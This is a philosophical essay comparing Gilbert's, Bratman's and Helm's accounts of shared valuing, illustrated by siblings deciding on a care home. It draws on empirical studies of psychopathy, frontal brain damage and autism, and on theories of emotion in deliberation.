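Miller, in *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's book of the same name, discusses a parallel case about intentions. Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill. Each then realises that they won't get that far and gives up the aim without telling the other. Gilbert holds that they still share an intention to reach the top, because their agreement stands. Miller replies that neither of them is now trying to reach it. They may still have an obligation, but he thinks the agreement itself can explain this, without a special kind of commitment.

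His reply seems even stronger for values. If Mara and Tom had each privately stopped thinking that their father's dignity mattered, Gilbert would have to say that they still shared the value until they agreed to give it up. It's more natural to say that they still owed it to each other to act as if they shared it.

Townsend notes in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* that philosophers widely accept that what Gilbert calls "collective belief" is an important social phenomenon, but fewer agree that it is really belief. Gilbert's account of values invites the same mixed response. It explains very well what it is for a council or a hospital to have an official value, which its members must uphold whatever they think of it. A brother and sister can have official values too, but when Mara wonders whether Tom shares her values, she is probably not wondering about those.

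### Giving a consideration weight

On Bratman's account, each person's private intentions matter. In "Shared Valuing and Frameworks for Practical Reasoning" (2004), he proposed that people share a valuing when they have interlocking policies, known to all of them, of giving weight to a certain consideration in their common reasoning.

For Bratman, a policy is a general intention. *Social Glue and Norms of Sociality* (Copp, 2015) explains why a single person might need policies about how much weight to give different considerations. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying home to look after his mother. Both were good, so his judgements about what was good didn't settle the choice. Bratman suggests that the man could adopt a policy of giving more weight to one of them in his later decisions, and that by following it he would still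 be governing his own life. A policy like this could also help Mara choose between acting on her guilt about the move and acting on her relief, which Arruda thought a consistent pattern of emotions couldn't do.

Bratman's *Shared Agency* (2014) gives detailed conditions for sharing an intention, which Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, sets out and examines. Since policies are intentions, we can apply the conditions to Mara and Tom's policy as follows:

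1. *Each intends that they both do it.* Mara intends that she and Tom give their father's dignity weight when they decide things about him, and Tom intends this too. It isn't enough for each to intend to do so in his or her own thinking.
2. *The intentions interlock.* Each intends that they do it by way of the other's intention as well as their own, by responding to what the other does, and through detailed plans that are compatible. So Mara can't be planning to hide the brochures for the cheap homes from Tom.
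3. *Each has certain beliefs.* Both believe that they will succeed in reasoning this way if they keep their intentions, and that each will keep the intention only if the other does.
4. *The intentions really do depend on each other.* If Tom dropped the policy, Mara might go on caring about dignity, but she would no longer intend that the two of them reason from it.
5. *All this is common knowledge between them.*

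Bratman adds that people *act* together on a shared intention when it leads to their actions through their responses to one another. If Tom visits a home and reports on the washrooms, and Mara then crosses the home off their list, they are acting on the policy.

Ludwig uses an example of two gangsters to show why the plans have to be compatible. Each has orders to kidnap the other and drive him to New York, and each knows the other's orders. Both intend that they travel to New York together, and each relies on the other's plan to lure him to a deserted lot, but they don't share an intention to go. But Ludwig thinks Bratman goes too far in requiring the plans to be compatible in every detail. Someone might occasionally sabotage a partner's contribution to avoid being outshone, as rival siblings do, and still intend to finish the job with them. Ludwig also doubts that sharing an intention requires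 the beliefs and the dependence. Mara and Tom might share the policy while it lasts, even if they don't expect their resolve to outlast their savings.

Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient but not necessary. He can therefore agree that some friends share a value through their feelings, as Helm describes, but not that this is the only way to share one.

Bratman's account also differs from Gilbert's over what happens if Tom changes his mind. For Bratman, sharing an intention does not in itself involve any special obligation to other people. If Tom drops the policy, he may be letting Mara down, but the shared policy is over. While it lasts, the pressure on Tom to be consistent and to stick to his plans comes mostly from the ordinary rationality of having intentions. Copp doubts that this is always enough, because Tom might also have a private policy of spending as little as possible.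 He could then be faithful to his own policies and still fail to keep the one he shares with Mara. *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* nevertheless finds that, on both accounts, the parties ought, other things being equal, to look for a way to work with each other and not just around each other.

### How the verdicts differ

The table compares what the three accounts imply about some versions of Mara and Tom.

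| What is true of Mara and Tom | Gilbert | Bratman | Helm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on a weight for dignity and keep to it, but Tom never feels anything about it | They share the value | They share it, if his conditions hold | They don't share it |
| Their emotions about it respond to each other's in all the right ways, but they have never settled how to weigh it | They share it only if their reactions express readiness to be committed | They don't yet have a shared policy | They share it |
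| They agree on a weight, but Tom privately drops the policy | They still share it, and Tom is violating the commitment | They no longer share it, though Mara thinks they do | It depends on what Tom goes on feeling |
| Neither cares about it any longer, but both keep to the agreement to please an aunt | They share it | They share it, if pleasing her is a good enough reason for a policy | They don't share it |

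Someone who already accepts one of the theories will think its column is obviously right. One test that assumes none of them is to ask what Tom would do if Mara released him from the agreement. If he is glad and books the cheap home, he was keeping his word to his sister and didn't hold the value with her. If he says he would still want their father to wash in private, it's much harder to deny that the value is his, however calmly he says it.

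Gilbert's account doesn't distinguish between these two Toms before Mara makes the offer, because both are jointly committed and both comply. Bratman's account could distinguish them if it required people to give the consideration weight for its own sake. This requirement would also let him avoid the awkward verdict about the aunt.

### Do such groups care about anything?

Helm objected in "Plural Agents" that, on accounts like these, people who act together pursue an end but don't, as a group, find it worthwhile. Two executors, a dead woman's solicitor and her bank manager, could illustrate this. Her will instructs them to preserve her rose garden. They commit themselves to treat the garden as precious, give it great weight in their decisions, and correct each other when one forgets to water it. Neither likes roses. They are protecting something the woman valued, and it would be strange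 to say that the two of them now value it.

Gilbert could answer that a group's valuing need not resemble one person's. The executors value the garden *as executors*, much as a judge may have to uphold a law she would have voted against. But the comparison supports Helm's view, because nobody would count that law among the judge's values.

Bratman's better answer is that the executors have their policy only because of their job. Copp takes a person's values to be stable, long-term policies that the person is content to have and intends to give significant weight. He thinks that someone with a settled policy of listening to jazz is governing herself by her values even if she judges jazz inferior to classical music. By this standard the executors don't value the garden, since they would drop the policy when the estate closed, but Tom may value his father's dignity.

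Helm could ask what it means for someone who feels nothing to be "content" with a policy. If it means being pleased with the policy, Copp has made emotion part of valuing. If it means only not wanting to change the policy, a man who has always checked the back door twice before bed would count as valuing door-checking. Bratman's defender could reply that Tom, unlike the door-checker, thinks his father deserves this treatment and can explain why. This also distinguishes Tom from Helm's chess computer, which has no view about whether winning is worthwhile.

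The objection works well against Gilbert, whose account doesn't require any member of the group to think that what the group values is worthwhile. It is less decisive against a version of Bratman's account on which Mara and Tom each endorse the policy for its own sake. Helm would have to show that a person who sincerely judges something worthwhile, and reliably acts on that judgement, can still fail to care about it. He may be able to, but his argument would then be about individual psychology rather than anything special about *sharing* a value.

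### People who don't feel alike

Another reason to want an account without shared emotion is that people differ greatly in temperament. Some cry at weddings, while others have never cried in public. People also can't produce feelings on demand, though they can make and keep commitments. If sharing a value requires shared emotion, a placid person may be unable to share values with an excitable family, however faithfully he lives by them, which seems insulting to him.

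Differences of faith raise a similar problem. Suppose a devout Catholic and an atheist volunteer at a hospice, taking turns at night so that nobody dies alone. She feels reverence, because she believes that the dying are about to meet God. He feels pity, and sometimes anger at how little can be done. Each would find the other's feelings hard to share. But they have a firm policy, they trust each other to keep it, and either would be ashamed to break it. They plainly share a value, even though they don't share a religion. Members of schools, hospitals and whole countries often have to rely on common values without a common religion too. Copp thinks that shared policies may be part of what holds a society together, and he reports Bratman's point that people can work together for a goal even when some of them don't value it.

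Helm can accept much of this, because his pattern doesn't require people's emotions to match. The placid man need only be a little sorry when things go badly and a little pleased when they go well. The volunteers may also share more feeling than their beliefs suggest, if both are distressed to hear that a patient died alone on a night when the rota failed. The argument from temperament therefore counts mainly against the view that people must feel the same things. It counts against Helm only if someone like Tom, who feels nothing at all, can share the value.

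A defender of the constitutive claim can also point out that people's need for a way to cooperate doesn't show that the way they find is a shared value. Countries with opposed values can keep treaties for decades. If some members of a society don't value its goal, as in Bratman's cases, perhaps the society has a common policy instead of a common value, and the policy serves its members well.

But each of the volunteers does care that nobody dies alone. Their case suggests an intermediate view, on which each person values the thing in the ordinary way, with their own feelings, and the policy makes the value shared. Emotion is then part of valuing, as Scheffler and Kubala think, but *shared* emotion isn't part of sharing a value. This view avoids the objection about the executors, because everyone involved cares, and it allows the Catholic and the atheist to care in their own ways. It can't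 count the Tom who feels nothing as sharing the value, but its defenders can accept that without conceding the constitutive claim.

Helm would probably doubt that the volunteers' feelings could stay separate for long. If the atheist went home early and a patient died alone, the Catholic would resent it, and the atheist would feel guilty for wronging her as well as the patient. Their emotions would then be connected in the way Helm describes. A defender of the combined view can agree that decent people would react this way, and add that the Catholic resents what the atheist did because it broke a policy they already shared.

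## Cases in which emotion and value come apart

We know little about Tom except that he keeps his agreement with Mara and feels nothing, so each side can describe his mind in whatever way suits its theory. More detailed cases leave less room for this, and we can use each of them to test the identity claim, the necessary-part claim and the claim that shared emotion is only the usual cause or sign of shared values.

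### Four imagined cases

A hospital ethics committee often applies the principle that adults who understand their condition may refuse treatment. It discusses a forty-year-old woman who refuses a blood transfusion and will probably die without it. The five members conclude that she understands this and tell the ward to respect her decision. None of them is upset, then or later. They seem to share a value without sharing an emotion. If so, the identity claim and the necessary-part claim are false, but the cause-or-sign claim is unaffected.

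But one calm afternoon is compatible with Helm's pattern, just as Tom's one calm evening was. Suppose a surgeon waits until the woman is unconscious and gives her the blood anyway. The case is a problem for Helm only if the members stay calm about this too and merely report him. They then start to resemble the executors who looked after a dead woman's roses because her will told them to. To make it clear that the members value the principle, we could add that they would campaign to restore it if the hospital dropped it. It's then hard to deny that they value it, but also hard to believe that they would campaign for years without any anger, hope or disappointment.

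A depressed person is a better counterexample, because we can say how she lost her feelings. Ruth and Ines have run a shelter for refugee families for twelve years. Last winter Ruth became severely depressed. She feels nothing when a family she has helped for two years gets permission to stay, or when the police deport another. She still comes in on Tuesdays to fill in the forms, and still argues with Ines about which family most needs the ground-floor room. The two stronger claims, taken strictly, imply that Ruth and Ines stopped sharing the value last winter and will share it again only if Ruth's feelings return. On the cause-or-sign claim, her numbness is a misleading sign of what she values.

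Ruth is unlikely to say she has given up the value. A defender of the stronger claims might answer that she is only keeping a promise, to Ines or to the person she used to be. We can test this as we did with Tom, by asking what she would do if Ines released her. If Ines tells her to stay home and Ruth asks who will see the family's lawyer on Thursday, she is thinking about more than her promise. A defender might also say that someone in Ruth's position would be ashamed of feeling so little, and that this shame would be part of Helm's pattern. That is a good point about people who are ashamed, but Ruth may be too numb to feel shame.

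Cases in which people feel different emotions are less of a problem. When a factory dismisses a woman for reporting an injury, one of her workmates, Dev, is furious, and another, Olga, is sad. All three claims allow that Dev and Olga share a value, since shared emotions needn't match. But they may not have the same concern. Anger involves seeing someone as having done wrong, whereas sorrow involves seeing something as a loss. Olga might have been just as sad if the woman had lost her job because the factory burned down. If so, Dev cares about justice and Olga about her friend. We could find out whether they share a concern by asking Olga whether Dev is right to be angry, and whether a generous payment with no admission of fault would satisfy her.

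A crowd can also feel the same emotion without having a value in common. When a town council refuses permission for a casino, Methodists who think that gambling ruins families may celebrate with the owners of the local betting shops, who were afraid of losing customers. Like Mara and Tom's leftover guilt about care homes, this case is a problem only for the identity claim. A defender of that claim could deny that the crowd really shares its joy, because the concerns behind it are opposed, but that brings back the worry about circularity. A better reply is that one evening's joy isn't a pattern, since the owners will be hopeful and the Methodists dismayed when the betting shops apply to open on Sundays.

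### Is a disposition to feel enough?

Only the cases of the committee and Ruth count against the necessary-part claim, and its defenders can reply that people who share a value need only be disposed to feel certain things. Jesse Prinz holds a similar view about individuals. According to Larsen (2020) in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Prinz thinks that someone who believes murder is wrong has a lasting sentiment against it, which makes her feel disapproval if she witnesses a murder. She doesn't have to feel anything when she says that murder is wrong, but if she watches a murder and feels no disapproval, then on Prinz's view she never truly believed it was wrong.

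Prinz's view could be refuted because he says when the feeling should occur. It easily accounts for the committee, whose members need only be prone to outrage at the surgeon. But it seems to imply that Ruth, who sees the police take a family away and feels nothing, lacks the relevant value. A defender can reply that depression masks her disposition. A glass packed in foam won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. Similarly, Ruth would be distressed if she were well.

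This reply is reasonable as long as we can tell whether Ruth is well without relying on what she feels about refugees. We usually can. Here, she sleeps badly, has lost her appetite and no longer enjoys music. If she still enjoyed her meals and cried at films but felt nothing for the families, depression would be a poor explanation, and we should probably conclude that she had lost the disposition. The defender must also say what would show that he was wrong. If Ruth recovers in every other way, feels nothing about the shelter for years, and keeps working there with the same conviction, he can no longer say that something is masking her feelings.

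If he drops these conditions, his reply makes the necessary-part claim too weak for any case to refute. Suppose he lets anything that prevents a feeling count as a mask, including a person's training or placid temperament. Then anyone who lacks a feeling would have it if nothing prevented them, even someone who plainly doesn't care. Or suppose he stretches "emotion" to cover calm conviction and readiness to act. Then the unfeeling Tom would have all the emotion he needed, and Bratman could accept the claim without changing his own account.

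Even a careful version of the reply addresses only half of what the constitutive claim requires. Five people who are each disposed to be outraged might each feel outrage alone. To share the emotion, they must also be disposed to respond to one another's feelings. A defender has to say that Ruth's depression masks this disposition too, so that Ines's grief would affect Ruth if she were well. This may be true, but their shared value would then depend on what they would feel together, even though they might have felt nothing together for months.

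### What psychopathic offenders know and what they care about

We can give imagined people whatever minds we like, so we should also ask whether any real people judge or care without typical emotion. Psychopaths are the obvious candidates. Clinicians use the term psychopathy for a personality marked by callousness, lack of guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Hervey Cleckley, who wrote an influential 1941 book about psychopaths, compared them to colour-blind people. In a passage that Larsen quotes, he says that a psychopath can repeat the words for love or goodness but doesn't realise that he fails to understand them.

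The psychologist James Blair tested this idea in 1995 with a task Elliot Turiel had developed for children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the experimenter describes a moral transgression, such as one child hitting another, or a conventional one, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The child says whether the act is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong in another place or if someone in authority allowed it. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it, but that wearing pyjamas would then be fine. Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all in custody and charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders responded in the same way to both kinds of transgression.

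Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that Blair's psychopathic offenders tended to deny that any transgression would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. They treated conventional wrongs, such as talking in class, like moral wrongs, such as hitting. Some philosophers got this backwards and concluded that for psychopaths all wrongs are merely conventional. The offenders may have failed to see the difference, but as prisoners they also had an obvious motive to claim that they took every rule seriously.

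In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. The offenders had to choose which transgressions were moral and which were conventional, so they could not do well by condemning everything equally. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. But some components of psychopathy helped to explain their performance, as did IQ, so the study doesn't show that psychopathy makes no difference. Still, it is better evidence than Blair's study because it had over five times as many participants.

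A person could pass this test by knowing what other people consider moral, without agreeing with them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study of American workers that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Both personal standards and knowledge of society's standards seemed to play a part in how psychopathy related to their answers. It is also unclear whether Turiel's task identifies moral judgements at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which children no longer distinguished conventional transgressions from moral ones when both seemed equally serious to them, so the task may mostly measure how bad an act seems.

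Other tests of moral judgement also show only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some, people decided whether to harm one person to save several. In others, they ranked reasons for and against an action, such as stealing a drug for a dying wife. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual decisions and at .10 with less developed reasoning. The larger figure means psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's decisions.

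A critic of the constitutive claim might take these results to show that moral judgement survives without much emotion. This is probably right, although Larsen warns against assuming that psychopaths have no emotions. They seem to have a weaker fear response than other people, for example, but they do feel fear. He proposes that the emotional deficits in psychopathy vary in degree and cause differences of degree in moral judgement. Small correlations are roughly what we should expect if he is right, but also if emotion matters little to judgement.

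The critic needs examples of people who *value* things without emotion, but psychopaths seem to judge things wrong without caring much about them. Marshall and colleagues describe a study by Maaike Cima's group, which found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as healthy people did, and concluded that the offenders know right from wrong but don't care. In another study, people with more psychopathic traits said that harm and fairness mattered less to their moral judgements. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students questioned about ten moral dilemmas, those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say that they *would* harm someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to judge it acceptable.

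People may be willing to sacrifice one person for several because they care about the several, because they don't mind breaking the rule against killing, or because they tend to favor action. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, used a statistical model to separate these explanations. Neither overall psychopathy nor any of its four facets was reliably related to how sensitive people were to consequences. So there is little reason to think that psychopathic people are coldly devoted to the general good.

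Someone who knows that an act is wrong but doesn't care is like the person who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. The evidence on psychopathy therefore fits Scheffler's view that valuing takes more than belief, and the critic can't use it as an example of valuing without feeling. But it is weak evidence that emotion is what must be added to belief, because psychopathic people also tend to differ from others in impulse control, honesty and how they treat people.

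### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries offer a cleaner comparison, since some patients lose emotions they once had but keep their intelligence. Adults who damage the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often feel much less compassion, shame and guilt than they used to. But we shouldn't assume that they have become psychopaths. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed brain-imaging studies and found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and this part of the brain.

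Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six such patients. Their intelligence was generally intact, but their skin responses to disturbing pictures were impaired. A clinician used interviews and relatives' reports to rate the patients, and judged five of the six severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The comparison groups were twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?"

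The patients answered normally when the scenario had nothing to do with morality, and when the harm was indirect, as in diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed over direct, personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Their odds of saying yes to such harm were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. They still agreed with everyone else about the clear cases. For example, all six said no to abandoning a baby merely to avoid the burden of caring for it. The whole difference came from 13 hard scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save several people, where their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

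Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary norms against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. They could follow either norm when it applied alone, but when the two conflicted, they lacked the horror that makes most people hesitate. This is awkward for Bratman, who explains shared values through common policies about how much weight to give different considerations. A patient and his wife might agree about every norm but, since his injury, weigh them differently. Bratman could reply that the feelings only help people decide how much weight to give each norm, much as a good memory might.

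The result seems solid. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies with similar findings, some in patients with the same damage and others in people with frontal injuries or dementia affecting the frontal lobes. It is less clear that reduced emotion explains the result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. But as *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out, a simple appeal to altered emotional responses can't explain why the patients choose the greater benefit in one task and reject it in the other.

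The patients may also have trouble imagining what is not in front of them. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to judge acts by their outcomes and overlook what the agent intended, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to harm someone. This could explain some of their unusual answers to the dilemmas without appeal to guilt or compassion. Koenigs and colleagues also asked only what people *would* do. The students' answers suggest that this differs from asking what is acceptable, so the patients' moral judgements may have changed less than the paper's title implies.

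All six patients refused to abandon the baby, which may be the most useful finding for Ruth's case. A person can evidently lose much of her compassion and guilt and still reject what she used to reject. But nobody asked the patients whether they cared about the baby or were just applying a rule. They had also learned their norms before the injury, when their emotions were intact, so their cases don't show whether someone could acquire a value without ever having felt anything about it.

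### Autism and the two-way difficulty

Jeanette Kennett thinks that autistic people have moral concern without the usual empathy. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, Kennett (2002) starts from the common view that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Researchers have also described lack of empathy as a critical impairment in autism, yet autistic people do not seem to be amoral. If autistic people lack empathy but are not amoral, lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. Kennett argues that the moral thinking of autistic people she calls "high-functioning" supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's. On this view, roughly, a moral agent needs reverence for reason or duty and doesn't have to be moved by other people's feelings.

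Kennett offers a philosophical argument about how autistic people think, not an experiment. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that anyone values things without emotion. Someone who has difficulty reading other people's feelings may still be indignant about cheating, guilty about breaking a promise or distressed by an animal's pain. Reverence for duty sounds like a feeling too. Helm could accept everything Kennett says about empathy, because his pattern consists of emotions like guilt and indignation, which a person can feel without first catching or imagining someone else's feelings.

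The premise that autistic people lack empathy is also doubtful. In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) argues that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both sides contribute to the difficulty, which he calls the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people are often badly wrong about what an autistic person thinks or feels, and may persist even when the autistic person corrects them. Milton suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, because they need to in order to get by. His argument is sociological and includes no measurements, and psychologists still dispute how much evidence supports it. But it is a good reason not to infer that someone feels nothing just because other people can't see what she feels.

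If Milton is right, Kennett's argument is much weaker, because moral concern in autistic people would no longer show that moral concern doesn't require empathy. The blog post *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) suggests that both groups may have limited moral agency in recognising each other's dignity, and that non-autistic people are more limited. This may overstate the point, since people can fail to recognise someone's feelings and still recognise her rights. But it would be odd to count the misunderstanding against only one group's moral agency.

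Milton's argument also bears on what it takes to share an emotion. Suppose an autistic teacher and her non-autistic colleague are both appalled when their school humiliates a pupil. She goes quiet and starts drafting a complaint, which he takes for indifference. He weeps in the staff room, which she takes for self-pity. Each feels a fitting emotion, about the same thing and from the same concern, but neither is aware of the other's feeling, so they don't meet the strict conditions for sharing an emotion. If they never learn to read each other, the stronger claims may imply that they don't share the value either, although both would resign over it. Defenders of those claims could avoid this implication by adopting Stein's looser view of shared emotion.

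### From one person to two

Participants in all these experiments answered individually, and none of the researchers asked whether a participant held a value *with* anyone else. The results therefore bear directly only on whether individuals can judge or care without typical emotion. They suggest that people can make many ordinary moral judgements with much less guilt and compassion than usual. It is still unclear whether anyone can care deeply about something without emotion, because researchers have mostly measured what people judge or would choose, not what they would make sacrifices for.

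A better study would recruit couples who have lived by some value for decades, and in which one partner has since lost most social emotion through a brain injury. Researchers could record whether that partner still gives up time and money for the value, accepts correction from the other, and objects when a stranger violates it. Suppose a third of the injured partners do all of this while feeling almost nothing. Gilbert and Bratman could say that these couples still share the value, and Helm that they no longer do, just as with Tom. All three could accept every measurement, because they disagree about what sharing a value consists in, and the study would only establish which behaviors and feelings occur together.

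The results would still matter to Helm. If the researchers found no such couples, he could more easily dismiss Ruth as merely hypothetical, although shared emotion might still be only a necessary cause of shared values. If they found hundreds, he would have to say that these people no longer share the values they still live by.

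## What emotions do when people reason together about a moral question

Mara and Tom still have to decide about the care home. An uncle might advise them to wait until they have calmed down, because guilt and exhaustion will cloud their judgement. The theory behind this advice is that people deliberate well only if they keep passions, emotions and desires out of it. Sharon Krause, in *How Deliberation Feels*, treats this theory as the dominant one in Western political thought. She writes about citizens deciding on laws that the state will force everyone to obey, but much of her argument applies to a brother and sister too.

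### Impartial passion

Krause agrees that passions can make people unfair, but denies that reason alone could settle what to do. One of her examples is an argument between two men about whether to write "she" instead of "he" for people in general. One of them is unmoved by appeals to equality, but gives in when the other reminds him that he is a gentleman. The theorist she takes the story from presents it as a case of reason at work, since the man has seen that his views are inconsistent. Krause replies that seeing the inconsistency isn't enough to settle which view he must drop, or whether he must drop either. She thinks he changes his mind because he wants to be a gentleman and to be consistent.

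She also cites patients with damage to brain areas associated with feeling, who can weigh the costs and benefits of several options but can't choose one. This evidence is less decisive than she suggests, since the patients Koenigs and colleagues tested had damage of this kind and still answered moral dilemmas. But answering a question about an imaginary boxcar is easier than choosing a care home, so such patients may still struggle with real decisions.

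Krause's argument also proves less than it seems to, because she counts even a calm wish to be consistent as a sentiment. By this standard, the version of Tom who feels no emotion but still wants his father to wash in private has enough sentiment to deliberate. So Krause may be right that nobody can deliberate without caring about something, but it doesn't follow that, as Helm thinks, caring consists in a pattern of emotions.

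Her more original suggestion is that a passion can itself be impartial. She takes from David Hume the idea of a moral sentiment, which is a feeling of approval or disapproval that someone has after considering how a thing affects everyone involved. Two rules determine which feelings count:

- People should consult the pleasures and pains of those affected, and not their own private reactions.
- They should discount feelings that come from prejudice or from mistakes about the facts.

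The first rule would improve many family discussions. Without it, Mara and Tom could spend an evening on how guilty each of them feels and hardly mention how frightened their father is. The second rule needs more care. Krause says that a man's sentiments about a law should carry no weight if he is mistaken about what it will do. If the father dreads the home because he thinks the staff will lock him in a cell, his dread is a poor guide to what the home is like. But he will be just as frightened on his first night there, which is a good reason for someone to stay with him.

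Krause also thinks that knowing about other people's feelings is not enough. She imagines a firm opponent of abortion who puts herself in the place of an unmarried pregnant teenager but keeps all her own convictions. This may only convince the opponent that there are good reasons not to get into that situation. To take the teenager into account in her deliberation, the opponent has to be moved by what the teenager feels.

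### Feelings as evidence

Krause counts Jürgen Habermas among the rationalists she opposes. His work laid the foundations of deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions are legitimate only if they result from free discussion among equals. Iris Marion Young also complained that Habermas's theory has no place for the feelings that accompany and motivate what people say, and Lynn Sanders objected that deliberation, unlike testimony, can exclude people who speak immoderately or emotionally.

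Neblo (2020), in *Impassioned Democracy*, argues that these critics have misunderstood what deliberative democrats mean by reason. Deliberative democrats contrast reason with arbitrary power, not with emotion. Habermas thought that feelings help justify moral claims in much the same way that sense perceptions help justify factual claims. According to Neblo, Habermas began his theory of moral discussion with Strawson's account of resentment and the other reactive attitudes.

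The comparison gives Mara and Tom a good answer to their uncle. Scientists still rely on sight even though a straight stick looks bent in water. They look again from another angle and ask what other people see. Similarly, because guilt sometimes misleads people, they have reason to check it rather than ignore it. As with Helm's phlogiston example, though, the comparison is imperfect, since Mara and Tom learned much of what they could check their guilt against in the same family.

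Neblo defends Habermas against Krause's charge, but Habermas and Krause still disagree. Habermas thinks people express their feelings as claims, then accept or reject those claims by argument. Krause thinks feelings also affect which claims people accept, because an argument strikes people as the better one only if it connects with what they care about.

Neblo distinguishes twelve roles for emotion in deliberation. Four roles matter especially to people in Mara and Tom's position, and he discusses most of them in some form.

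### Noticing what is at stake

Emotion helps people pick out what they ought to be thinking about. People who live in a city, for example, can get so used to seeing homeless people that they stop feeling compassion. Neblo worries that they may then stop recognizing that the homeless have any moral claim on them.

On their tour of the care home, Mara and Tom pass a whiteboard in the corridor that lists, by name, which residents need help in the toilet. Tom thinks the system is efficient, but Mara winces and then works out what bothers her. She can tell Tom, and he can take it into account without having the same reaction, so only one of them needs to feel the emotion and report it.

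Neblo gives the example of a citizens' panel in Oregon that considered whether repeat drunk drivers should face mandatory minimum sentences. One participant described being hit by an impaired driver and what followed. The others then tried to turn this and similar stories into reasons for and against the law. They could do this without having felt what she felt.

A report helps only someone who already cares about the right thing. If Tom had no concern for his father's privacy, he would learn only that his sister disliked the whiteboard. To that extent, Krause is right that people must be moved by one another's concerns. But Tom's concern could be calm, and it needn't be an emotion he shares with Mara.

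Sharing the emotion could even make Tom and Mara worse at noticing things. Two witnesses who saw a car crash from different windows are more useful if they haven't already talked it over. Similarly, if Tom winces because Mara does, his reaction adds little evidence, and it adds none if he only mirrors her. They might do better to tour the home on different days and then compare what upset them.

### Testing a proposed answer

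Suppose they have provisionally decided to tell their father that he is going away for a fortnight's rest, and never to correct this. They reason that he will forget the conversation and be less frightened. Neither can find anything wrong with the argument, but Mara is still uneasy.

Neblo thinks a feeling like hers is a reason to suspect that something has gone wrong. He quotes William Rehg, who says that emotions alert us to "the limit of rational articulation". Mara can withhold her consent for now even though she can't yet say why. Neblo observes that most people have let someone better informed hurry them into a conclusion, and understood only later why they were right to resist. By Sunday, Mara may be able to give Tom a reason he can assess, because she realises that she is picturing her father in a lucid hour, asking when he can go home and seeing from her face that she has lied.

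If no one ever found a reason for her unease, it should gradually count for less. It might be left over from the childhood rule that families do not use care homes. William James wrote that people recognise a rational conclusion partly by a feeling of ease and rest, but a convenient conclusion can produce the same feeling in someone who is very tired.

Mara's report is enough to reopen the question, but not to settle it if she and Tom want an answer that each can regard as "ours". Tom can't find out for Mara whether she can live with the plan, so each of them has to test it. They don't have to feel the same thing when they do, and neither person's feeling has to depend on the other's.

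If Tom felt nothing, he could still test the plan in other ways, such as asking whether he would lie to a father who was likely to remember. He might do well in easy cases but, like the patients with frontal damage, answer differently from other people when two norms conflict. Mara and Tom are also most likely to need a test when norms conflict.

### Committing themselves to act

The decision will take up Mara and Tom's Saturdays for years. Neblo says that emotions typically play a large part in getting people to act on the norms they accept, and cites a study in which emotional political advertisements increased participation in politics.

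Mara can tell Tom how determined she is, but he still needs a motive of his own to get into the car on a wet morning. That motive doesn't have to be an emotion they share, and perhaps it doesn't have to be an emotion at all. Ruth, for example, felt nothing and still came to the refugee shelter on Tuesdays.

Shared feeling may help less directly, by giving each of them some assurance about the other. If Tom cries as he signs the forms, Mara has more reason to rely on him than if he just tells her he is upset too, which is easy to say. But people who are deeply moved in October can lose interest by March. If Mara mainly wants to know who will visit in March, a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense may give her more assurance than tears.

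### Holding one another to account

Suppose Tom then misses three visits, and Mara tells him she is angry. He replies that he has noted this, and starts visiting again. On Gilbert's account, nothing is missing from his response, because Mara had the standing to rebuke him and he has complied. On Helm's account, her resentment calls for Tom to feel guilty, and he hasn't responded that way. Many people in Mara's position would agree with Helm. She wanted Tom to see that he had let her and their father down, but he treated her complaint as just a reminder to visit.

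So this job requires emotions from both Mara and Tom, at least if Mara wants more than better attendance. Neblo similarly argues that, in practice, accepting a norm amounts to being prone to feel shame after breaking it. But, like the other emotions in Helm's pattern, Mara's resentment and Tom's guilt need not be shared in the strict sense. Mara and Tom could also disagree about whether guilt is called for, and would then have to deliberate about what to feel, much as people do on Gibbard's account of morality.

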